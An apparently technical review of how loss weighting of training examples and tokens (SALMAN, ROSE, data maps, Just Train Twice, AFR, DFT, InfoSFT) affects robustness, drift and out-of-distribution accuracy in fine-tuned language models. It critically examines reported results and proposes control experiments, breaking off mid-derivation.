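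The weighted models score higher than the ordinary ones in 28 of the 32 comparisons, the same in three and lower in one. But all 32 of the ordinary models' scores match, to two decimal places, those that Neerudu and colleagues published in 2023. The two sets of models may therefore differ in more than their example weights, which would make the result less impressive.

Newly fine-tuned models would almost certainly have differed from some of those values by 0.01 or more, especially on CoLA, where the scores run from 0.05 to 0.96. Cheng and colleagues don't say where the ordinary scores come from, but the most likely explanation is that they copied the published scores or tested the published models. If so, the two sets of models may also differ in learning rate, length of training and random seed. The comparison is weakest for BERT, because Neerudu and colleagues had downloaded its fine-tuned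 versions.

The drift comparison may rest on better-matched runs. Neerudu and colleagues found that GPT-2 stayed closest to its checkpoint on RTE and WNLI, but the ordinary model in the SALMAN experiments has a lower layer-12 CKA, meaning less similarity to the checkpoint, on RTE than on CoLA. Cheng and colleagues therefore probably trained at least some of the ordinary models themselves. On both SST-2 and CoLA, the ordinary model's accuracy fits a whole number of correct answers only if it was truncated, while the weighted model's fits only if it was rounded. The two figures may have been calculated separately, which isn't evidence of a mistake but is a reason to want to see the code.

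Some of the weighted scores on edited text are also hard to believe. A score above 1 means that the edits improved the model's result. Half of the 16 weighted scores on SST-2 are above 1, compared with one of the 16 ordinary scores. The weighted GPT-2 scores 1.02 after the character edit, which replaced roughly one character in ten. Given its reported clean accuracy of 92.3%, it would have classified about 94% of the edited reviews correctly, compared with about 79% for the ordinary model. One possible cause is that the clean and edited scores are not comparable, for example because they came from different test sets.

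In CoLA, dropping a verb or swapping words often makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical, so a model that judges grammar well should change its answer. If the test keeps the original label, that correct change counts as an error. The weighted GPT-2's rise from 0.10 to 0.47 when nouns are missing could therefore mean either that it copes better with damaged text or that it relies less on grammar.

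The robustness score can even rise because a model got worse on clean text. If BERT's correlation on CoLA fell from 0.56 to 0.40 on clean text and stayed at 0.10 on edited text, its score would rise from 0.18 to 0.25. Cheng and colleagues give no results on clean text for the weighted BERT models, so we can't rule this out.

### Combining the weights with ROSE

In *ROSE*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) restrict which of a model's parameters can change at each fine-tuning step, to try to block updates that teach the model superficial cues.

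The first-order version of ROSE runs each batch through the model twice, with different random dropout each time. It measures the KL divergence between the two sets of output probabilities, in both directions, and computes the gradient of this divergence for every parameter. A large gradient means that changing the parameter would strongly affect how much the two outputs disagree. ROSE updates only the parameters with the smallest gradients, for instance the lowest 60%, and leaves the others unchanged for that step. The update uses the ordinary classification loss.

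A second-order version holds back parameters whose current gradient differs too much from its recent average, and an ensemble version combines the two. Jiang and colleagues tested all three on AdvGLUE, a set of GLUE examples altered with 14 kinds of attack and then checked for quality.

Cheng and colleagues added their weights to ROSE and fine-tuned RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was pretrained for longer. The table shows percentage accuracy on AdvGLUE. In QNLI, the model must decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The figures for ordinary fine-tuning come from Jiang and colleagues.

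| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | ROSE | ROSE with SALMAN weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 24.05 | 37.67 | 41.22 |
| RTE | 28.15 | 35.49 | 40.75 |
| QNLI | 27.43 | 44.19 | 48.02 |

The weights added between 3.6 and 5.3 points, on top of a larger gain from ROSE itself. Accuracy on the unaltered tasks stayed at 94.84% for SST-2 and 78.34% for RTE, and rose from 92.19% to 92.81% for QNLI. All the AdvGLUE figures are below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, because the attacks produce examples that tend to fool models of this kind.

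These gains are the best sign that the weights help with adversarial robustness, but they correspond to only about five extra correct answers on SST-2, four on RTE and six on QNLI. The AdvGLUE development sets for these tasks contain 148, 81 and 148 examples, respectively.

The baseline has the same problem as the scores on edited text. All six ROSE figures, clean and adversarial, match those Jiang and colleagues published for first-order ROSE. The published figures are averages over five random seeds, after a search for good settings. Cheng and colleagues don't say how many seeds they used for the weighted version. ROSE can also be sensitive to its settings. Changing one setting of the ensemble version from 0.5 to 0.3 lowered its average over the clean and adversarial tests from 65.02% to 58.42%, a bigger change than any gain from weighting.

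The training objective may also have changed. Jiang and colleagues use the KL divergence only to select parameters, then discard its gradient. The formula that Cheng and colleagues give for the combined method adds the divergence to the loss:

w(x) × task loss + λ × KL divergence

where w(x) is the example's weight and λ sets the strength of the second term. If they trained with this formula, they added a penalty on unstable outputs along with the example weights. The most robust 5% of examples, which have a weight of about 0, would then teach the model almost nothing except to give stable outputs.

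This penalty probably does not explain the gains. Jiang and colleagues also combined first-order ROSE with R-Drop, an earlier method that adds such a penalty to the loss. On AdvGLUE, the combination was less accurate than ROSE alone on SST-2 (32.30%) and QNLI (39.46%), and only slightly more accurate on RTE (36.05%). The example weights may well have contributed to the gains, but finding out how much would take matched runs.

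### Why might the weighted models have drifted less?

Cheng and colleagues argue that robust examples add little to the features that generalise, while harder examples make the model learn finer distinctions. They say that giving easy data less weight keeps the model from specialising too narrowly and preserves more of what it learned in pretraining.

This argument has a gap, because learning finer distinctions is a reason for a model to change more. The effect of easy examples late in training may fill it. Once a model classifies an easy review correctly, it can still reduce the loss by stretching its sentiment feature to become more confident. Giving such reviews less weight would reduce this stretching and raise CKA, though the model would not necessarily keep more information from pretraining. This explanation works only if the robust examples are also the easy ones.

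If Cheng and colleagues' explanation is right, shuffling the same weights among the examples at random should remove the benefit, and giving the largest weights to the least fragile examples should make drift worse. They report neither control for fine-tuning, though they did use a random baseline when selecting prompts for attacks on language models.

A simpler possibility is that the weighted model drifted less because it effectively learned from less data. The linear weights reduce the effective sample size by a quarter, whichever examples they favour, so if this explanation is right, shuffled weights should reduce drift just as much. I find it unconvincing on its own, because the number of training steps stays the same and noisier gradients could just as easily move the model further from its pretrained checkpoint.

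The weighted run may also have taken smaller steps, because the linear weights average one half and Cheng and colleagues may not have rescaled them. If so, an ordinary run at half the learning rate should drift as much as the weighted one. Adam would cancel most of this effect, so the explanation is plausible only if they used a different optimiser for GPT-2.

A more serious alternative explanation is that the weighted model fitted the training set less closely. If so, its unweighted average training loss would be higher than the ordinary model's, and the gap in drift would shrink with longer training. The weighted model's higher accuracy on CoLA is consistent with this explanation, because if the ordinary run went on for too long, stopping it earlier could have produced both better accuracy and less drift.

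The remaining possible explanation is chance, which could account for the RTE result on its own. Chance is a less plausible explanation for CoLA, where CKA rose by 0.16, but without repeated runs nobody knows how much layer-12 CKA varies between seeds. If the gap is due to chance, it should change sign in some repeated runs.

The table sets out what each explanation predicts for drift, relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

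| Explanation | Shuffled weights | Reversed weights | A more direct check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile examples preserve pretrained features | no reduction | more drift | probes for properties unrelated to the task |
| Less effective data | same reduction as SALMAN | same reduction | ordinary training on a random 75% of the data, for the same number of steps |
| Smaller steps | same reduction | similar reduction | dividing the weights by their mean |
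| Less fitting of the training set | reduction if the fit is worse | depends on which examples are hard to fit | comparing models at equal unweighted training loss |
| Chance | varies by seed | varies by seed | several seeds for each method |

More than one of these could be true at once. For example, smaller steps would also lead to a looser fit in a short run.

The controls would take little compute. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa with about 110 to 125 million parameters. CoLA has about 8,500 training sentences, and fine-tuning GPT-2 on them takes minutes on a modern graphics processor. Five seeds each of ordinary, SALMAN-weighted, shuffled and reversed training would make 20 runs per task. The larger LLaMA models appear only in the ranking and attack experiments, so it is also unknown whether the weights have the same effect at that size.

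The reversed runs, which favour robust examples, would be especially useful for comparing the reasoning behind FLOW and SALMAN. If those examples mostly have low loss under the checkpoint, FLOW's reasoning predicts less drift than in ordinary fine-tuning, while SALMAN's predicts more.

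## Does training on hard or fragile examples help on unfamiliar data?

Cheng and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for text from an unfamiliar source. The closest evidence comes from research on hard examples, most of it from 2019 to 2023 and on models of roughly BERT's generation. Extra training on hard examples often raised accuracy on unfamiliar data, by about 2 points in some experiments and as much as 18 in others, and usually lowered in-distribution accuracy by less than 3 points. The gains depended heavily on how the researchers chose the examples. Zheng and colleagues, who sorted examples by fragility instead, found that training on the fragile ones made a model easier to attack.

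### How hard examples can break a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. In MNLI, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. Word overlap is a well-known shortcut in this dataset, because pairs that share many words are entailments unusually often. A model can score well by counting shared words, but it will then wrongly predict that "The president advised the doctor" entails "The doctor advised the president".

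In a set of 100 training pairs with two possible labels, a shortcut might give the right label for 90. The other ten are hard for any model that relies on the shortcut. If all pairs have equal weight, a model that follows the shortcut is right on 90% of the total weight. If each of the ten exceptions has a weight of 9 and the other pairs keep a weight of 1, that share falls to 50%, which is no better than random guessing. To reduce its loss further, the model has to use some other feature.

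The extra weight also gives labelling errors more influence. If three of the ten exceptions are exceptions only because someone mislabelled them, the share of the total weight on those three rises from 3% to 15% (27 out of 180).

In real data, hard examples include more of these exceptions than a random sample would. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) trained a bag-of-words classifier, which averages the word vectors in each sentence and ignores word order. They collected the "forgettable" MNLI pairs, which the classifier either got right and later got wrong during training, or never got right. The table compares these pairs with the whole training set.

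| | All training pairs | Forgettable pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average word overlap, entailments | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Average word overlap, other pairs | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Contradictions with a word such as "not" or "never" | 31.5% | 9.9% |
| Other pairs with such a word | 10.4% | 11.5% |

Both shortcuts correlate slightly with the wrong label among the forgettable pairs. Training only on these pairs would slightly push a model towards treating shared words as evidence against entailment.

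*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) connects the same idea to data maps. The training examples that a weak model trained on MNLI got confidently wrong tended to be in the map's hard-to-learn region. Such mistakes are expected when the model relies on a shortcut that gives the wrong label, but they also occur when the example itself is mislabelled.

### A second round of fine-tuning

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on all 392,703 MNLI training pairs for three epochs, then on the 63,390 forgettable pairs for three more at a lower learning rate. They tested out-of-distribution performance on HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs with high word overlap, where relying on shared words does no better than chance.

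They repeated the experiment on two other tasks. In QQP, the model decides whether two questions are paraphrases, and the OOD test, PAWS, contains pairs of questions that use the same words in a different order. In FEVER, the model decides whether some evidence supports a claim, and models that judge the claim without using the evidence score poorly on the OOD test, FEVER-Symmetric. The table gives BERT's accuracy before and after the second round.

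| Training data and OOD test | In-distribution accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, HANS | 84.4% → 83.1% | 62.9% → 70.5% |
| QQP, PAWS | 90.9% → 89.0% | 34.5% → 48.8% |
| FEVER, FEVER-Symmetric (version 1) | 86.1% → 87.1% | 57.7% → 61.0% |

A second round of training on 63,390 random MNLI pairs left HANS accuracy at 63.6%, so the gain came from the choice of examples, not the extra training. The SALMAN experiments lack this kind of control.

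Larger models also gained from the second round. The accuracy of XLNet-large, a language model from 2019, rose from 76.1% to 83.1% on HANS and from 48.4% to 65.2% on PAWS. The PAWS results are less certain than the HANS ones, because the test has only 677 pairs and BERT's accuracy after the second round had a standard deviation of 5.2 points across random seeds. BERT's 48.8% is also no better than guessing, although it is far better than an accuracy of one in three.

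Part of the HANS gain may come from a change of threshold. Before the second round, BERT could already tell many of the entailments in HANS from the other pairs, but only with a very high probability threshold for answering "entailment". After the second round, the usual threshold of 0.5 worked best. The model had become less ready to answer "entailment", which helps on HANS but doesn't require it to have learned much about sentence structure.

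The second round also failed to help on three other difficult test sets, including AdversarialNLI, which people wrote to fool trained models, and a subset of MNLI that a model cannot solve well from the second sentence alone. BERT's accuracy on that subset did rise, from 76.5% to 78.0%, when Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues instead used examples that were forgettable for a small network trained on only the second sentence. Hard examples seem to help mainly when they contradict the shortcut that the test exposes, and somebody has to guess which shortcut that will be.

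BERT also had to be trained on the ordinary examples first. When it was trained only on the 17,748 pairs that were forgettable for BERT itself, its accuracy was 49.6% on MNLI and 37.9% on HANS, compared with 74.7% and 50.8% for the same number of random pairs. Training only on the pairs that were forgettable for the bag-of-words model gave 68.2% on MNLI and 55.4% on HANS, compared with 79.9% and 51.8% for a random set of the same size. This raised out-of-distribution accuracy on HANS by 3.6 points but lowered accuracy on MNLI by 11.7 points.

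### Training on ambiguous examples alone

Swayamdipta and colleagues got better results from hard examples alone, using a different definition of hard and a larger share of the data. They ranked the examples with a data map, then trained RoBERTa-large from its pretrained checkpoint on a third of them. The "ambiguous" third contains the examples for which the model's probability of the correct label varied most during training, and the "hard-to-learn" third contains those for which it was lowest on average.

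The out-of-distribution (OOD) tests were WSC, a set of questions about which noun a pronoun refers to; NLI Diagnostics, which covers a range of linguistic phenomena; and Adversarial SQuAD, whose passages contain added misleading text. Each cell gives in-distribution accuracy, then OOD accuracy, in per cent.

| Training data and OOD test | All data | Random third | Hard-to-learn third | Ambiguous third |
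|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, WSC | 79.7, 86.0 | 73.3, 85.6 | 77.9, 87.2 | 78.7, 87.6 |
| SNLI, NLI Diagnostics | 92.0, 61.8 | 91.3, 60.4 | 91.8, 62.0 | 92.2, 63.5 |
| MNLI, NLI Diagnostics | 90.2, 65.0 | 89.8, 64.6 | 89.5, 65.3 | 90.1, 66.9 |
| QNLI, Adversarial SQuAD | 93.7, 81.7 | 92.7, 78.3 | 93.3, 83.3 | 93.8, 83.9 |

Models trained on the ambiguous third scored 1.6 to 2.2 points higher on every OOD test than models trained on the full dataset, and at most one point lower in-distribution. These gains are small, and the SNLI and MNLI figures are the best of three runs rather than averages. But all four rows show an OOD gain, which would be surprising if the choice of examples made no difference.

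When the set of ambiguous examples was 17% of WinoGrande or smaller, the model did no better than chance, even after several restarts, while random sets of the same size still worked. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous examples with easy ones made training succeed. In-distribution accuracy was then higher than with a random set, but OOD accuracy was not. SALMAN is unlikely to fail this way because it keeps nearly all the robust examples, at a reduced weight.

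A later test with a stronger model, DeBERTaV3-large, was less favourable. In *FTFT*, Du, Gatt and Nguyen (2023) fine-tuned this model on MNLI and used the three rounds of AdversarialNLI as the OOD test. They first trained a reference model to identify ambiguous examples, then trained the main model on the most ambiguous 33%. They also varied the reference model.

| Reference model | MNLI | AdversarialNLI, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
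|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all training data) | 91.15% | 59.90% | 45.10% | 42.08% |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 90.92% | 59.02% | 46.08% | 41.85% |
| BERT-large | 89.37% | 62.00% | 48.60% | 44.73% |
| ELECTRA-small | 90.84% | 50.68% | 39.92% | 37.10% |
| TinyBERT | 89.26% | 42.47% | 34.38% | 33.56% |

Using DeBERTaV3-large as its own reference model, as in the original cartography experiments, produced no clear gain. Selecting examples with the weaker BERT-large gave a more useful set and raised accuracy by 2 to 3.5 points. BERT-large may have suited this test especially well. It scored only 20.1% in round 1, far below the 33% expected from guessing, so its weaknesses are presumably close to those that the question writers exploited.

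Using the smallest reference models seriously hurt performance on unfamiliar data. According to Du and colleagues, a very weak model learns the easy examples slowly, so the probabilities it gives their correct labels keep changing and the data map marks them as ambiguous. For the difficult examples, those probabilities stay near zero throughout training, so the map marks them as hard to learn. Selecting the "ambiguous" third then gives the main model mostly easy examples. With ELECTRA-small as the reference, in-distribution accuracy was still 90.84%, so the usual validation set would have shown almost no sign of the problem.

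A weak reference model can help if one selects the examples it gets wrong, but it can do harm if one selects those on which its predictions vary. The bag-of-words model helped even though it was less accurate on MNLI than TinyBERT (64.0% against 67.3%). Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues counted examples that the weak model never learned as forgettable, whereas a ranking by variability tends to leave them out. They also trained the main model on the full dataset first.

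FTFT combines a small reference model with early stopping. With DeBERTaV3-small as the reference, it took 52% of the computation of ordinary fine-tuning and gave about the same OOD accuracy. With ELECTRA-base, it took 80% and scored between 0.9 and 2.3 points higher on the three rounds. These results support FTFT at least as much for saving computation as for improving generalisation. Du and colleagues used accuracy on OOD development data to decide when to stop training, so the test data were not completely unfamiliar.

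### More weight on misclassified examples

SALMAN weights examples rather than selecting them, and two methods from the same period do the same. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train a model for a limited time, collect the training examples it gets wrong, then train a new model with extra copies of those examples.

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, use smooth weights instead. Their method, AFR, first trains a model in the ordinary way on 80% of the data. It then retrains only the last layer on the remaining 20%, with each example's weight proportional to

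e^(−γp)

where p is the probability that the first model gives to the correct label and γ controls how strongly the weights favour poor predictions. (A further factor balances the classes.) With γ = 4, an example at p = 0.1 has about 25 times the weight of one at p = 0.9 in the same class. AFR needs the held-out 20% because the first model gets almost every one of its own training examples right, which leaves few mistakes to find there.

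Both teams measured worst-group accuracy, as in the group DRO experiments. In Waterbirds, the model can use the background as a shortcut for telling waterbirds from landbirds, so it does badly on waterbirds photographed over land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and there are few blond men. In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the model can use mentions of certain demographic groups as a shortcut. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

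| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | AFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3, 72.6 | 93.3, 86.7 | 94.2, 90.4 |
| CelebA | 95.6, 47.2 | 88.0, 81.1 | 91.3, 82.0 |
| MNLI | 82.4, 67.9 | 78.6, 72.6 | 81.4, 73.4 |
| CivilComments | 92.6, 57.4 | 91.1, 69.3 | 89.8, 68.7 |

The improvements are very large on images and more modest on MNLI. But worst-group accuracy is a narrower test than OOD accuracy, because the test examples come from the same source as the training data. A higher score means the model is more accurate when a known shortcut fails. It might still do badly on text from a new source with different problems.

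Liu and colleagues also tested whether the particular misclassified examples mattered. In Waterbirds, they replaced each one with a random example from the same group, such as another waterbird over land. Worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. The benefit came from giving more weight to groups that contradict the shortcut or whose label is rare, and had little to do with how difficult each image was. Ranking examples by any property, including fragility, could produce the same benefit if enough members of those groups ranked near the top.

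On MNLI, misclassification is an imprecise way to find examples from the worst group. That group, neutral pairs with a negation word, made up about 1% of the training data and 2.2% of the misclassified examples. The model got 67.1% of the group wrong, which implies that roughly 30% of the whole training set was misclassified and received extra weight. That may be why the gain was smaller on MNLI than on Waterbirds, where the worst group made up 1.2% of the training data and 19.1% of the misclassified examples.

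Better formulas for the weights may not solve this problem. Qiu and colleagues trained a small network to find weights that would balance the groups in CelebA, using only the first model's predictions and the correct labels, but it could not balance them. When they used the true groups to set the weights, worst-group accuracy reached 86%, compared with AFR's 82%, so an example's loss lacks some of the information needed to weight it well.

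AFR's first, ordinary round of training may move the model's features a long way from the pretrained checkpoint, but its second round retrains only the last layer and leaves the representations that feed into it unchanged. The weights used in that second round therefore raised worst-group accuracy only by changing how the model used features it already had. The threshold effect in BERT's HANS results fits the same pattern. So better results on difficult data don't require the fine-tuned model's representations to be closer to the checkpoint or further from it.

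### Labels, timing and tuning

Mislabelled examples are a danger in all these methods, but how much harm they do seems to depend on the dataset. Swayamdipta and colleagues' detector of labelling errors flagged only 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande examples, and removing errors before retraining made little difference. It flagged about 15,000 of 500,000 examples in SNLI. If all 15,000 were in the hard-to-learn third, they would make up about 9% of it.

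Mislabelled examples may help to explain why the ambiguous third did better than the hard-to-learn third on all four out-of-distribution (OOD) comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.6 points. If a model keeps giving an example's wrong label a low probability, that probability varies little, so the example is less likely to count as ambiguous. This is also a reason to prefer moderate weights to extreme ones when nobody has checked the labels.

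Just Train Twice also depends on when the first model stops training. If it stops too early, it gets nearly everything wrong, and if it trains for too long, it has no mistakes left. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 epochs worked well. Liu and colleagues also tried updating the list of misclassified examples while the second model trained. A fixed list gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%. Updates every 50 epochs did no harm (88.6%), but updates every 10 or 20 epochs lowered accuracy to 77.1% and 72.1% respectively. Frequent updates probably keep shifting weight onto whatever the model finds difficult at the time, and away from the groups that contradict the shortcut.

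The choice of settings can erase the benefit. When Liu and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice for average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, both lower than with ordinary training tuned for the worst group. A developer who has no examples of the unfamiliar data, or of the groups on which the model fails, might therefore pick settings that remove the benefit.

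Very few validation examples with group labels may be enough for tuning. AFR achieved nearly its full gain on Waterbirds when the researchers tuned it with only five such images. But someone still had to know that the background was a shortcut to label those five.

### Fragile examples

None of these methods selects examples by fragility, so their results may not apply to fragile examples unless those examples also tend to contradict shortcuts. There is a reason to doubt that they do.

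If a model treats "never" as a sign of contradiction, deleting the word may change its answer from right to wrong on a sentence pair that is a contradiction, and from wrong to right on a neutral pair. Both pairs are fragile, but only the neutral one is a counterexample to the shortcut. Ranking examples by loss separates the two, because the model has low loss on the contradiction and high loss on the neutral pair, but a ranking that ignores the label may not separate them.

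Extra weight on both kinds of pair could even strengthen the shortcut, because the pairs that follow it are more common. If MNLI's three labels are equally frequent, the percentages Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues report imply that about 60% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions. Researchers have already sorted MNLI into groups by label and negation, so it would be easy to count how many of the examples with the most fragile SALMAN scores are in each group.

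Zheng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on training with fragile examples. They ranked the training examples in SST-2 and QQP by BERT's average loss under attack, then trained a new BERT on half of each dataset. The "swing" half contains the examples whose loss under attack varied most. They tested with TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with similar ones to change the model's answer.

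| Training data | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 under attack | QQP accuracy | QQP under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 92.1% | 6.1% | 90.1% | 20.8% |
| Most fragile half | 93.1% | 4.7% | 86.2% | 18.3% |
| Swing half | 91.6% | 17.2% | 88.9% | 20.6% |
| Most robust half | 91.1% | 23.9% | 75.5% | 28.7% |

Training on the fragile half gave higher ordinary accuracy than training on the robust half on both tasks, by 2 points on SST-2 and nearly 11 on QQP. On SST-2 it also beat training on the full set. This supports Cheng and colleagues' idea that robust examples add relatively little to what a model learns. Under adversarial attack the order reversed, and BERT did best when trained without the fragile half. These tests measured only in-distribution accuracy and adversarial robustness, so they don't show how either half affects accuracy on data from an unfamiliar source.

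The results under adversarial attack seem to contradict the AdvGLUE gains Cheng and colleagues report for their weights. One possible reason is that the two teams measure fragility differently, and Zheng and colleagues' measure overlaps more with difficulty. Another is that removing half the data is harsher than reducing its weight. With SALMAN's linear weights, the more robust half of the examples still has a quarter of the total weight.

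Another experiment by Zheng and colleagues brings the two sets of results closer together. They found that BERT quickly became overconfident on the robust examples, driving the training loss on them towards zero before it had learned all it could from them. To prevent this, they applied a technique called flooding to the robust half and trained normally on the rest. Flooding replaces an example's loss ℓ with

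|ℓ − b| + b

where b is a small positive number. While ℓ is above b, this equals the ordinary loss. Once ℓ drops below b, the gradient changes sign and training pushes the loss back up. With b = 0.2, a level that they used on SST-2, this happens when the probability of the correct label passes about 82%.

Flooding raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 6.1% to 46.0% on SST-2 and from 20.8% to 39.4% on QQP, while ordinary accuracy changed by less than one point. Label smoothing, which trains the model to be slightly less than fully certain, had a similar effect. Reducing the weight of robust examples, as SALMAN does, may also limit overconfidence on them. But if overconfidence is the problem, flooding targets it better, because robust examples keep their normal influence until the model is fairly confident, whereas SALMAN weakens their influence from the first step.

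TextFooler chooses which words to replace by measuring how the model's probabilities change, and both techniques alter those probabilities. The gains may therefore be partly due to the model being harder for this kind of attack to search, and it may not be equally robust to every change of wording. Tests with BERT-Attack and TextBugger showed gains in the same direction, but these attacks also use the model's output to guide their search. It would be useful to test the model with an attack that does not depend on its confidence, or on texts altered in advance using a different model.

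Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to make it fail, can also improve robustness and accuracy on new data by different amounts. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) compared several versions of it on sentiment analysis. Altering the words, or adding altered texts to the data beforehand, gave better robustness, while altering the word embeddings gave better generalisation. Results on attacked text are therefore a poor substitute for an OOD test.

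### Larger language models

Most experiments so far use classifiers with at most a few hundred million parameters, on tasks where each example has one correct label. Du and colleagues leave text generation, including instruction following, to future work. Researchers have since applied similar ideas to larger generative models. Liang and colleagues cite one method that emphasises hard samples and another that adjusts sample weights according to the current loss. Their own software, DataFlex, also includes loss-based weighting.

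In experiments with Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, methods that choose training examples according to the model's current state consistently gave better MMLU results than ordinary training on all the data. Some of these methods choose examples by loss and others by gradients, so they do not all favour hard ones. The gains are out-of-distribution in the sense that the MMLU questions come from a different source than the training data.

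A gain on MMLU is harder to interpret than a gain on HANS. MMLU mainly tests knowledge that a model acquires in pretraining, so a higher score after fine-tuning may mean that the model forgot less, rather than that it learned something more general from the chosen examples. Comparing each fine-tuned model with the checkpoint it started from, on the same questions, would help distinguish these explanations. So would a control trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples, like the random second round in the BERT experiments.

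Hard examples are also more difficult to define for text generation than for classification. A classifier makes one prediction per example, but a written answer may contain hundreds of tokens. Its average loss can be high because of one wrong fact, an unusual name or an unfamiliar style throughout. A single weight for the whole answer applies equally to all of its tokens, including the many that the model already predicts well.

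## Should weight go to likely, unlikely or in-between tokens?

Since 2025, most research on loss weighting for large language models has given every token of an answer its own weight. FLOW computes one loss per example under the checkpoint. The newer methods mostly start from q, the probability that the model currently gives to the next correct token, and update the weight as q changes:

loss = −Σ w(q_t) log q_t

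Ordinary SFT sets w = 1 for every token. The alternatives differ mainly in how they weight tokens with a low q. Such a token may reflect a fact the model has yet to learn, an error, or a different wording of something the model already knows.

### Ordinary fine-tuning as reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. For a single token, the standard update, called the policy gradient, is

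Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y), summed over all tokens y

where π(y) is the model's probability of token y, r(y) is its reward, and ∇log π(y) is the direction in parameter space that raises log π(y) fastest. Suppose that only the correct token earns a reward, r. All the other terms are then zero, and the update is q × r × ∇log q. Ordinary SFT uses ∇log q, so the two are the same if r = 1/q.

In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) see this hidden reward as a flaw, because a token with q = 0.01 gets a reward of 100 and a token with q = 0.5 gets 2. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), sets the reward to 1 for every correct token. The update becomes q∇log q, so in practice DFT multiplies each token's loss by q and treats that q as a constant when computing the gradient. Since q∇log q = ∇q, DFT in effect maximises the probability of the correct token, whereas SFT maximises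 its logarithm.

Wu and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that the 1/q reward makes gradients excessively large and training unstable. The reward of 100 goes to a token that the model would write only one time in a hundred, so the two factors cancel. SFT pushes up the correct token's score with a strength of 1 − q, which is never more than 1. It does push hardest on the least likely tokens, but only experiments can show whether that is a mistake.

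DFT does nearly the opposite of methods that favour hard examples. Wu and colleagues contrast it with focal loss, an older method that multiplies the loss by (1 − q)^γ to concentrate on badly predicted cases. They suggest overfitting is now a bigger problem than underfitting.

They fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked maths solutions and tested them on five sets of maths problems. The average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with SFT and to 31.6% with DFT. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 1.0% to 6.3% with SFT and to 11.0% with DFT. After DFT, the tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas, so DFT had apparently done little to make the models copy the style of the solutions.

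Weighting each token separately was essential. When Wu and colleagues weighted whole solutions by their probability, the 1.5B model scored 15.8%, slightly below its score before fine-tuning. A solution's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a solution of 100 tokens with probability 0.9 each gets a weight of 0.00003, and nearly all the weights are close to zero. Weighting by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which corrects for length, gave 17.2%.

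DFT did poorly on factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. An answer the model hasn't learned has a low q, so DFT gives it a low weight.

Part of DFT's advantage in maths may also come from how Wu and colleagues tested the models. They sampled answers at a temperature of 1, so the model sometimes picked unlikely tokens. *InfoSFT* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training but tested with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. On MATH500, Wu and colleagues had found 43.8% for SFT and 64.9% for DFT with the 1.5B model. With greedy decoding, SFT scored 61.6% and DFT 59.2%. DFT had made the model almost deterministic, so random sampling hurt it less. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, DFT was still 12 points ahead under greedy decoding.

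### A weight that peaks in the middle

Sabbaghi and colleagues propose a weight that is low for very unlikely tokens and zero for very likely ones:

w(q) = q × [logit(p̄) − logit(q)]₊

Here logit(q) = log[q/(1 − q)] is the log-odds of the correct token, p̄ is a constant set to 0.93, and the small plus sign means negative values become zero. Since logit(0.93) = 2.59, a token with q = 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5 × (2.59 − 0) = 1.29. A token with q = 0.01 has log-odds of −4.60 and gets a weight of 0.01 × 7.18 = 0.07. A token with q = 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94, so the difference is negative and the weight is 0.

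The table also shows the push on the correct token's score, w × (1 − q).

| Probability q | SFT: weight, push | DFT: weight, push | InfoSFT: weight, push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1, 0.99 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.07, 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0.50 | 0.5, 0.25 | 1.29, 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 1, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0, 0 |

SFT pushes the unlikely token about twice as hard as the middling one, whereas DFT pushes it about 1/25 as hard as the middling one and InfoSFT about 1/9 as hard. The InfoSFT weight is highest at q ≈ 0.57.

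### Deriving the weight from a KL budget

The formula comes from asking how far training should move a token's probability if large departures from the base model carry a cost. Let π₀ be the model before the update, and let the new model π maximise

reward × π(correct token) − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where a larger β keeps π closer to π₀. The solution adds u = reward/β to the log-odds of the correct token and scales all the other tokens down by a common factor.

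Sabbaghi and colleagues then choose u to bring the new model as close as possible to the expert who wrote the answers. They do not try to raise the token's probability to 1, because an expert could often have written something else. If the expert would use this token with probability p, the KL divergence from the expert to the model changes by

log(q eᵘ + 1 − q) − p u

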